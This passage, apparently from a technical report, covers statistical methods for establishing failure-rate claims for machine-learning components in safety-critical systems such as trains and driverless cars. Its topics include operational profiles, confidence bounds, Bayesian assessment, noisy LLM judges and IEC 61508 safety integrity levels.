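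Leaving out improbable cells excludes rare conditions from testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest counting the classifier as always wrong in the omitted cells. This is safe, but if those cells make up 1% of use, no amount of testing elsewhere can support a claimed error rate below one in 100.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the model by randomly sampling small regions around collected images and weighting each region by its estimated probability of use. As described, this method seems to count probability of use twice, because common conditions already supply more of the collected images. Suppose 90% of the images show clear weather and 10% show fog, with equally varied images in both. A random sample already gives fog the correct 10% influence, and weighting the sample by 0.9 and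 0.1 reduces that to 1.2%.

The assumption of one correct answer per cell may also fail for a train. An image of a person in dark clothing at night may differ from an image of the empty track by a faint change in a few pixels. Keeping one correct answer per cell would then require a tiny r and even more cells.

### Building a profile from statistics

Wiesbrock assigns probabilities to conditions described in words rather than to pixels. A probabilistically extended ontology (PEON) is a structured list of what can occur in the operational design domain (ODD), with a probability for every combination. Ten parameters with five values each would need almost ten million probabilities, too many for anyone to write down or keep up to date.

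The modeller instead specifies 50 marginal probabilities, meaning how often each value occurs regardless of the others. Many of these are public. Each season takes up a quarter of the year, and wind speeds in Germany follow a known family of curves. The modeller then adds dependencies, some of which are rules, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are tendencies, such as temperature rising towards midday or high-speed lines having gentler curves, and the modeller sets how loosely each one holds.

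An algorithm completes these into a full distribution that keeps every marginal probability and follows the dependencies as closely as possible. Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If the two were independent, 3.5% of cases would combine snow with warm weather. Deleting this impossible combination and rescaling the rest would reduce snow from 5% to 1.6%, which contradicts the weather record. The algorithm has to move the probability instead:

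| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

Testers draw combinations from the completed distribution and turn each into a concrete case, so "fast" might become 87 km/h. In the railway project behind the method, a simulator rendered these cases as scenes. Because the simulator places every object, the correct answers are known without separate labelling.

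Wiesbrock and Großmann tested this idea on a network that classifies pedestrians by attributes such as age. The developer's accuracy figure for the network was about 95.5%. Test sets that gave every combination of attributes equal weight produced clearly different figures. Sets that followed each attribute's marginal probabilities came much closer, whether those probabilities came from the dataset or from the experimenters' estimates. Adding dependencies between attributes brought the figure closer still. However, all the test images came from the network's own training data, so the experiment shows that a rough model of how attributes are distributed can recover a dataset's average accuracy, but not that it can predict accuracy on a real street.

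Marginal probabilities also don't determine how often conditions occur together. If 10% of cases occur at dusk and 5% in fog, fog at dusk could make up anything from 0% to 5% of cases. A classifier that misses half of all obstacles in fog at dusk and 1% elsewhere would have a failure rate of 1.2% if fog and dusk were independent, but 3.5% if fog occurred only at dusk. The estimated failure rate therefore depends on how the modeller describes the dependency. Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none. That is reasonable for planning tests, but a reliability claim also includes a confidence level, and the usual calculation of confidence doesn't account for the possibility that the modeller guessed wrong.

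### Performance by situation

A correct average can hide a condition in which the system hardly works. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) estimate reliability separately for each situation (a combination of conditions, such as fog at dusk) and also estimate how often each situation occurs. Multiplying each reliability estimate by the situation's frequency and adding the results gives an overall figure, as in Zhao and colleagues' model.

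They applied the method to an object detector and a public collection of driving images. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% |
| Clear, day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% |

The method estimates 25% rather than 22.7% (5 out of 22) because it starts each situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes the fraction 6 ÷ 24. This hardly matters with thousands of observations, but it prevents absurd conclusions from very few. For example, the detector missed the only truck pictured in fog at night, and the method estimates a detection rate of 33% there instead of zero.

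Herd and colleagues place fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where performance appears adequate but the evidence is thin. But a rate of 25% is not adequate next to 65%. With 22 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 45%, which is entirely below 65%. That interval assumes the observations are independent, which they may not be, since several people can appear in one photograph. Fog at dawn or dusk is therefore probably a weakness as well as a gap in the data.

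The weighted total for people was 65.3%, the same as the simple average, because the frequencies of the situations came from the same images. The weights would change the estimate only if an operator supplied the frequencies for its own roads. Here, the method made the stated uncertainty more cautious, about 21 times larger on the method's own scale.

A vehicle in use may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it calculates an 80% probability that it is raining and fails to detect a person, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one. Situations with little data are sensitive to mistakes in this sorting. Misclassifying ten typical clear-day observations as fog at dawn or dusk would raise the estimate for that situation from 25% to 37%, even though ten observations are only 0.2% of the clear-day data.

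### Testing rare conditions without distorting the rate

Completeness and representativeness conflict when conditions are rare. In those images, 22 of the 24,650 people (0.09%) appear in fog at dawn or dusk, so a representative sample of 1,000 people would contain about one. A suite designed for completeness might test that situation as often as a clear day, but its raw average would then reflect performance in a place where such fog is as common as clear weather.

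Passing a representative test also doesn't protect everyone. Wiesbrock imagines a limit of one missed person in 100 million and a detector that misses one light-skinned person in ten billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. With equal numbers of both, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though the detector misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. He concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately. By the same reasoning, it must also hold separately in fog.

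Stratified sampling serves both aims. Testers divide the domain into strata, such as weather conditions, and decide how many tests each stratum gets. They then weight the results by real use:

estimated failure rate = Σᵢ (share of use of stratum i) × (failures in i ÷ tests in i)

Suppose one in 1,000 people on the track is there in fog at dusk. The classifier misses 30% of these people and 1% of the rest, so its true failure rate is 1.03%. The railway can afford 2,000 labelled images, each with one person. The table compares three ways to divide them, with approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

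| Ordinary images | Fog-at-dusk images | Expected misses | Raw failure rate | Weighted failure rate | Margin for the weighted rate | Margin for fog at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,998 | 2 | 20 + 0.6 | 1.03% | 1.03% | ±0.44 | too few images |
| 1,800 | 200 | 18 + 60 | 3.9% | 1.03% | ±0.46 | ±6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 + 300 | 15.5% | 1.03% | ±0.62 | ±2.8 |

With only two images of fog at dusk, the classifier has a 49% chance of passing both, in which case nobody notices a problem. Reallocating about 200 test images to fog at dusk barely affects the precision of the overall rate and shows that the classifier misses nearly a third of the people in those conditions.

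The railway should then set a separate failure-rate limit for fog at dusk, because even if the classifier missed every person in those conditions, its overall failure rate would rise only from 1.03% to 1.1%.

Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend Neyman allocation, which divides the tests among strata to make the estimate of the overall failure rate as precise as possible. In its standard form, the number of tests in a stratum is proportional to its share of use times √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the stratum's failure rate. In this example, that assigns nine images to fog at dusk. (The formula they print lacks the square root and would assign 42.) Nine images are too few to check a separate limit for that condition, so testers who need one should first reserve enough images for the dangerous condition and then optimise the allocation of the rest.

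Importance sampling applies the same principle to individual test cases. A tester draws each case from a convenient distribution instead of the real one and multiplies its result by

weight = probability in real use ÷ probability in the test

If the test samples fog at dusk 100 times as often as it occurs in real use, each miss there counts as a hundredth of a miss. Sampling common conditions too rarely makes the estimate very unstable. If clear weather makes up 70% of use but only 0.1% of the tests, a single miss in clear weather counts as 700 misses. The method also requires knowing how likely each case is in both the test and real use, so it doesn't work for generated test cases whose real-use probability is unknown.

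Failures can be rare even within one small cell, so Dong and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The tester generates variations of an image, keeps the 10% that bring the classifier closest to a wrong answer, generates new variations from those, and repeats. If it takes six steps to reach errors, their probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 variations per step, this takes about 6,000 trials, while simple random testing would need a million to expect one error. The estimate still depends on which variations the tester considers natural. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs in a cell are equally likely, but real changes in light or weather affect many pixels together.

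### When the profile is wrong

An error in the profile matters most when it misstates how often the system meets conditions it handles badly. Misjudging the split between two conditions with the same failure rate has no effect. In the three-cell example, if snow accounts for 10% of use instead of 5%, and clear weather for 65%, the overall failure rate for the same classifier rises from 2.7% to 3.65%.

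A railway that has recorded its results separately for each weather condition can recalculate the failure rate without new tests, including for a line in Sicily or Saxony. It can also calculate how much the profile could affect the rate, which stays between 1% and 20% for any mix of these three conditions. If the railway knows only that snow makes up between 3% and 10% of use, it can base its claim on 10% and reduce the share of clear weather to match.

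New weights do not help if a condition has no tests. They also fail if conditions change within a stratum, for example when "snow" used to mean light flurries and now means blizzards. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile continuously from live data and watching for sudden changes. This takes less work than monitoring the failure rate because it needs no labels, but it cannot detect a classifier that gets worse in familiar conditions.

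CUBICS collects successes and failures during use, but it gives old and new observations equal weight. If a detector had succeeded in 99% of 10,000 earlier cases but only 90% of the latest 1,000, the estimate would still be about 98%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to give old evidence less weight. They also note that the overall figure covers only the situations on the list, so a condition nobody has imagined is assigned no share of use, and failures in it are left out of the estimate.

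## How many tests support a given failure rate

Even a test sample that is representative of real use can understate the failure rate by chance. A classifier that misses one obstacle in 100 has a 37% chance of detecting every obstacle in 100 random images, each containing one obstacle. A reliability claim therefore needs an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, computed so that it has only a small, stated probability of falling below the true rate. The examples here use 5% unless noted otherwise.

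### When every test passes

Suppose a tester draws n cases independently and in the proportions of real use, and the system fails on a share p of such cases. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%.

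Supporting the claim that the railway classifier misses at most one obstacle in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 images with an obstacle in them, and the classifier must detect the obstacle in every one. Images of empty track do not count because they contain no obstacle to miss.

If the system fails once or twice, the same claim needs more tests:

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
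|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion |

Allowing one failure requires 58% more tests, but it makes a good system less likely to be rejected. A classifier that fails once in 1,000 cases has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 100, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests and so being rejected if no failures are permitted. With 473 tests and one permitted failure, the chance of rejection drops to 8%.

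The tester has to choose the plan before seeing any results. Suppose someone plans 299 tests but extends the run to 473 after seeing one failure. Under that policy, a system that fails in exactly 1% of cases passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Testers who want to stop whenever the results look good enough can use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at every sample size at once. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses one for this reason. The resulting bound is somewhat wider than one from a fixed plan.

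### The exact binomial bound

For any number of failures k, the standard bound is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures in n tests would have a chance of 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. With two failures in 1,000 tests, it gives 0.63%, about three times the observed rate of 0.2%.

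The margin of error used in opinion polls is a poor substitute for the Clopper-Pearson bound when failures are rare. It is proportional to the square root of the observed failure rate, so it would be zero after ten tests without a failure, even though ten tests can't prove that a system never fails. The Clopper-Pearson bound errs on the safe side because failures come in whole numbers, and the chance that it falls below the true failure rate is usually a little under 5%.

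Both bounds assume independent tests, but successive frames from a train's camera are not independent, because a classifier that misses a person in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe such a system by the probability that any given execution fails and the probability that an execution fails if the previous one did. If the second probability is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 100 then takes about 2,950 consecutive tests without a failure, instead of 299. A railway can avoid most of the problem by counting each encounter with an obstacle as one test, however many frames it lasts.

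### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, calculates how long it would take to test for rates this low. In their example, a system may have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. One copy of the system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the average wait would be 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

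In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours as reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, that rate gives about a 10% chance that at least one of them suffers the failure, and the system is only one of many on board. These figures imply about 100 million flying hours in total. Even if the whole fleet retired without an incident, that would be only a thirtieth of the three billion hours the zero-failure rule requires.

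Reliability growth models extrapolate from the record of failures and repairs during development to project how reliable a program will become. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. In the testing of one command and control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold.

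These models also usually assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, so a safety-critical program has to run for a long time after each repair. The assumption is even weaker for a neural network, since retraining changes the whole network.

Testing is similarly limited in what it can show about redundant systems. If two detection channels each miss one obstacle in 10,000 and fail independently, both would miss the same obstacle once in 100 million cases. About 30,000 tests without a failure could support the figure for each channel. But a fallen tree half hidden by fog is hard for both to detect, so their failures may not be independent, and showing that joint failures are rare enough would take 300 million tests of the pair. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at failure rates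 this low. The voter that Gleirscher and colleagues propose for trains is still a sensible design, but multiplying the two channels' failure rates does not prove how safe it is.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that seldom have to act and can be tested much faster than real time. A system that received one input a month would need only about 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second, because a much higher probability of failure would be acceptable for each input. Obstacle detection partly fits this description. If a train met an obstacle once in 1,000 hours (an invented figure), a tolerable rate of one undetected obstacle in ten million hours would allow one miss in 10,000 encounters. Supporting that rate again takes about 30,000 tests without a miss, while testing by the hour would take 30 million hours, more than 3,400 years.

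For learned components, labels are often the scarce resource. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would take 35 days to process three billion, but people labeling them at five seconds an image would need about 2,600 working years.

### Road miles

Driverless cars are the best-known case. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to this figure in a widely cited 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports their result that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a fatality to support a claim that they match that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over twelve years to cover that distance.

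That distance only supports the claim that the cars are no worse than people, and only if nobody dies. If the cars were 20% safer, it would take about five billion miles to show that they were safer at all. Over that distance, we would expect 43 deaths instead of 54, and a smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

Waymo's driverless cars have now covered a similar distance. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

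This is strong evidence about injury crashes, which happen often enough for their rate to be estimated. For illustration, if human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, they would have had 270 over this distance, and Waymo's cars 49. The 95% interval around a count of 49 runs from 36 to 65, which would put the true reduction between 76% and 87%. With sampling error this small, the main doubt is whether the human benchmark is fair, since Waymo chose it.

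Evidence about deaths is much weaker. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving Waymo's cars, 270 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the rate of 1.09 for human drivers. One death would raise the bound to 1.76. The comparison is also rough, because the human rate is an average over all American roads, while Waymo's miles come only from the places it serves.

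The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars, averaged over the roads and software versions they used, were in far fewer injury crashes than the human drivers in the comparison. It does not by itself establish that they kill fewer people, that the newest software version is as safe as the average of its predecessors, or that the cars would do as well in a snowy city.

### Starting from prior evidence

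Bayesian inference includes what an engineer knew before the test, all of which the zero-failure rule leaves out. The engineer starts with a prior, a distribution giving the probability of each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% confident that these cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever of them gives the least favourable conclusion. With a clean record, this prior puts the 90% on a rate of exactly ε, the engineering goal, and the remaining 10% just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to claim. If θ is the initial confidence, then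 after n clean miles

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

For the claim that the cars match human drivers, p is 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the other two results follow from the formula.

| Initial confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | Clean miles needed |
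|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows that the reduction in testing comes from the assessor's prior beliefs. Someone who is already 95% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs no road test to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe. "Confidence" here means the probability, given the assessor's beliefs, that the claim is true, whereas in the zero-failure rule it describes how often the procedure would accept a bad system.

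Those beliefs need their own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem without learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional means and which stops the car when the learned parts go wrong. High initial confidence in the learned parts themselves is harder to defend. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that assessors can argue that a conventional program is possibly perfect. They doubt that anyone could say so of a neural network for a real-world task, because failures are too easy to find.

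A failure adds many miles to the driving this method requires. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the exact binomial bound requires about 1.15 billion miles, while conservative Bayesian inference with 90% initial confidence requires 3.88 billion. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of a rate below ε, because the assessor never stated a belief about lower rates.

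The method can also carry evidence over from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no new miles. Zhao and colleagues find that the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own if the assessor is 99% certain, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain. The 170 million is more than the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor no longer has a direct belief that the new version meets the goal.

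An assessment meant to be conservative can turn out to be optimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one question, such as the probability of meeting a limit, need not be the worst case for another, such as the expected failure rate. When it is not, an assessor who reuses it will err towards optimism. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with failure records. They consider a monitor that decides whether to overrule a driverless car's plan, with two false alarms and two missed dangers in 50,000 decisions. Many logs would record only four failures, without their type. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious attempts to handle the missing detail can produce dangerously optimistic claims. A railway should therefore log missed obstacles and false alarms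 separately from the start.

### Proving most of the domain and sampling the rest

Tests are wasted on inputs for which someone can prove that the system works. Ray and Thakkar divide a program's inputs into regions, following the branches in its code. An automatic solver tries to prove that the program behaves correctly throughout a region, and the tester samples only where the solver gives up. If the unproved part makes up a share w of real use and the target failure rate is τ, the number of clean tests needed falls from 3/τ to

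n = 3w/τ

For a target of one in a billion, the saving is large:

| Share of real use left unproved | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| everything | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | none |

In one example, a small monitoring program can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. One solver call proves the program correct for all smaller inputs, which account for 99.43% of use. Every test can then be drawn from the remaining 0.57%, and each provides as much evidence as 176 tests drawn from all use.

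On 126 benchmark programs, the combined method computed the exact failure rate for 59, and a method using proof alone did so for 51. Plain sampling never gave an exact answer, but its typical margin was narrower (0.05 percentage points against 0.3) because many of the programs had measured failure rates close to zero, where sampling intervals are narrow. Combining the methods helps mainly when failures are rare and concentrated in a few regions.

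This calculation depends on an accurate value for w, the share of uses that fall in the unproved region. If that share is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, three million clean tests support a failure rate of one in 100 million, ten times the claimed rate. Ray and Thakkar assume the input distribution is known, but they had to invent one for the benchmarks.

Their tool also handles only programs that compute with whole numbers. The arithmetic doesn't rule out neural networks, and Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs for small collision avoidance networks could replace the solver, with tests used only for the cells where proof fails. The method can't yet handle camera images because nobody can define such regions for them.

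### Assuming the shape of the distribution

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how often rare failures occur from a few hundred or thousand samples by recording how close each one came to failing. The tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes about 1,000 slightly altered copies and notes the highest score the network gives to any wrong class for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the tester can use their mean and standard deviation to calculate how often a score will cross a danger threshold, even if none in the sample did.

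For one image, the scores of altered copies averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of altered copies would cross it. For another image, the threshold was 3.71 standard deviations above the mean, so about one copy in 10,000 would cross it.

The scores are usually not normally distributed. Levy and Katz found a normal distribution for fewer than 13% of 10,000 small photographs. They therefore apply a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale to bring the scores closer to normal, and test the fit again. If the fit is still poor, the method returns no answer. It succeeded for 82% of the images in one experiment and 90% in another. An average over the successes leaves out the images whose scores still fit poorly, which may not be safe.

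Passing the test of fit also does not guarantee sound results, although Levy and Katz say it does. Suppose one altered copy in 100,000 triggers a completely different response. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 99% chance of containing none of these, so the scores can pass the test while the calculated tail omits the most important failures.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that computes the exact share of inputs that violate a requirement by dividing up the input space. On six small artificial networks, the two agreed to within one percentage point. But the true violation rates ranged from 10.6% to 95%, and at such rates, counting violations among 10,000 random inputs also gives a margin of error of about one point or less. For the network with the lowest rate, RoMA estimated 9.64% instead of 10.60%, an error nearly ten times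 as large as a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000.

The comparison was also meant to cover ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks with about 300 neurons each. Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours on any of the five networks tried. RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes, and its estimate was that 97% to 99% of inputs met the requirement, but there is no exact figure to check this against. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) wrongly gives the impression that ACAS Xu supplied the exact baseline.

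The assumption that scores are normally distributed also fails in some tests of language models. Levy and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms in 1,821 film review sentences and found that the scores were normally distributed for 82% of the sentences with one version of a model and 75% with another. When they introduced typing errors instead, the scores failed the normality test even after transformation. The estimates were still close to the exact values (94.44% against 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%). This agreement is reassuring about averages, but errors that occur in one altered sentence out of twenty are easy to estimate without assuming any distribution.

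RoMA examines the surroundings of one input. *gRoMA* (2023) extends it to a whole category, such as all images of pedestrians, by averaging the scores of randomly chosen inputs and adding an error bound. Levy and Perl propose using the pair to certify high-risk AI systems and illustrate this with an emergency braking system limited to one failure in a billion hours. The error bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any values between 0 and 1. For a margin t and 99% confidence, it requires

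n = ln(100) ÷ (2t²)

With t at one in a billion, n is 2.3 billion billion images. The zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion tests for the same confidence, so at this level the certificate would require far more images than the testing it is supposed to replace. It would also cover less, because gRoMA starts from images that the network already classifies correctly and so leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the original image.

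### When the judge makes mistakes

All these bounds assume that the tester can recognise a failure. For a chatbot, the test oracle is often another language model, and its errors add to those of the system under test. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, write the relation as

reported rate = false alarm rate + (catch rate − false alarm rate) × true rate

The catch rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of cases, and the judge has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 outputs there are 100 failures, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good outputs. The reported failure rate is therefore 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and running more tests makes this estimate more precise without correcting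 the error.

Missed failures weaken a bound on the failure rate less than false alarms do. If a judge never raised a false alarm but caught only half of all failures, 3,000 unflagged outputs would support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

If both error rates are known, the tester can reverse the formula:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

This correction turns 1.09% back into the true rate of 0.1%. But a tester who thought the false alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1% would get 0.21%, more than double the true rate. The correction is therefore only as accurate as the calibration, in which people label a smaller set of outputs that the judge has also assessed.

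Feng and colleagues build the uncertainty of that calibration into the pass mark. To show that the true rate is below a limit α, they first convert α into the rate that the judge would report at that limit, α′. They then require the observed rate to stay below

α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × C(1 − C)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × F(1 − F)/m₀]

C is the catch rate and F the false alarm rate, both estimated from the labelled set. N is the number of outputs that only the judge assessed, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled good outputs. The three terms under the root account for random variation in the large sample, the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence.

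Suppose the limit for the same chatbot is 0.5%. The judge would report a failure rate of 1.45% at that limit, and it reports 1.09%. With N at 100,000 and 1,000 human labels, the pass mark falls below 1%, so the chatbot fails even though its true failure rate is a fifth of the limit. With 5,000 labels, the pass mark is about 1.2% and the chatbot passes. But 5,000 human labels would have been enough without the judge, because they would contain about five failures, for which the exact binomial bound is 0.21%.

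Feng and colleagues show that a judge improves on human labels alone only if it is accurate enough, and that the required accuracy is high when failures are rare. When the judge's sample is very large, its false alarm rate must be below roughly the failure rate being certified. In their main example, which has a failure-rate limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, a judge with a false alarm rate of a few per cent can help a great deal. The normal approximation used to set the pass mark is also doubtful when the labelled set contains only a handful of failures for estimating the catch rate.

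For rare failures, it takes less work to have people review every output that the judge flags. In 10,000 outputs from this chatbot, they would review about 109, confirm about nine failures and discard the false alarms. The exact bound for nine failures is 0.157%, and dividing by the catch rate of 90% raises it to 0.174%. Testers still need evidence for the catch rate, which they can gather by giving the judge known failures. These have to resemble the failures that occur in use, since a judge that catches 90% of obvious errors may catch far fewer subtle ones.

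## Fitting a reliability claim to the risk of its domain

A failure rate of 0.17% would be excellent for software that drafts letters but disastrous for software that helps land aircraft. Anyone who relies on such a figure has to know what the system does, what counts as a failure and how much harm a failure would do. A supplier who advertises a product as "99% accurate" gives none of this information.

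In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. A full claim has eight parts. The table gives invented examples of each part for three hypothetical products that a supplier could call 99% accurate.

| Part of the claim | Drafting assistant | Screening test | Aircraft function |
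|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Model, prompt and document store of 1 December | Software 2.3 with one type of X-ray machine | Weights, camera and flight computer, by part number |
| Domain | Customers' emails about water bills, in English | Adults at mobile clinics in one region | Daytime approaches in clear weather to 50 listed runways |
| Failure | A draft with a wrong amount, date or rule | Missing tuberculosis, or flagging a person without it | A runway position that is badly wrong, with no warning |
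| Measure | Share of drafts | Share of the sick missed, share of the healthy flagged | Share of approaches |
| Bound | 1% | 10% missed, 5% flagged | 1 in 10,000 |
| Confidence and evidence | 95%, from 8 failures in 1,500 drafts | 95% for each, from 20 misses among 300 sick people and 80 false alarms among 2,000 healthy ones | 95%, from 30,000 simulated approaches without a failure |
| Assumptions | Staff check every draft before sending it | Laboratory cultures give the right diagnosis | The simulator is realistic, and a second position source checks each result |
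| Period of validity | Six months, or until the tariff, prompt or model changes | One year, or until the software or machine changes | Until any listed part or runway changes |

Accuracy is a misleading measure for the screening test. If one person in 200 has tuberculosis, software that reports "healthy" for everyone is 99.5% accurate but misses every case. Among 10,000 people, 50 of them sick, a test exactly at the limits in the table would find 45 of the sick, miss 5, and flag about 500 healthy people. It would be only 95% accurate, less than the software that finds no one.

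The drafting assistant can have a loose bound because an employee reads each draft. Pan and colleagues would also count a system as successful when it recognises that it lacks information and passes the case to a person. That is sensible, but an assistant that passed every email to a person would have a perfect record. The buyer therefore also needs to know what share of emails the assistant answers.

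### From severity to a target

Safety engineers base a reliability target on the harm they want to prevent. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, they usually identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and work out how far the risk has to fall to become tolerable. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once every five years if nothing stopped it, and an overflow could kill someone. If the company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years, the automatic shut-off can fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act. If an overflow would only spoil some stock, the company might tolerate one in 200 years, and the shut-off could fail once in every 40 times.

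IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands in the table come from a text of the standard's first edition (International Electrotechnical Commission, 1997).

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent or continuous |
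|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | from 1 in 100,000 to under 1 in 10,000 | from 1 in a billion to under 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | from 1 in 10,000 to under 1 in 1,000 | from 1 in 100 million to under 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | from 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | from 1 in 10 million to under 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | from 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | from 1 in a million to under 1 in 100,000 |

The shut-off that prevents a fatal overflow needs SIL 3, while the one that protects stock needs SIL 1. No single system may claim a failure rate below the SIL 4 band. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the band's lower limits for both rare and frequent demands. HSE misstates the limit for rare demands as one in a million, ten times stricter than the standard's one in 100,000.

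Demands are "rare" if they occur no more than about once a year. Reading the wrong column can greatly overstate a system's safety level. For example, a classifier that fails once in 100,000 demands appears to reach SIL 4 in the column for rare demands, but at ten demands an hour it fails once every 10,000 hours, which is ten times too often even for SIL 1.

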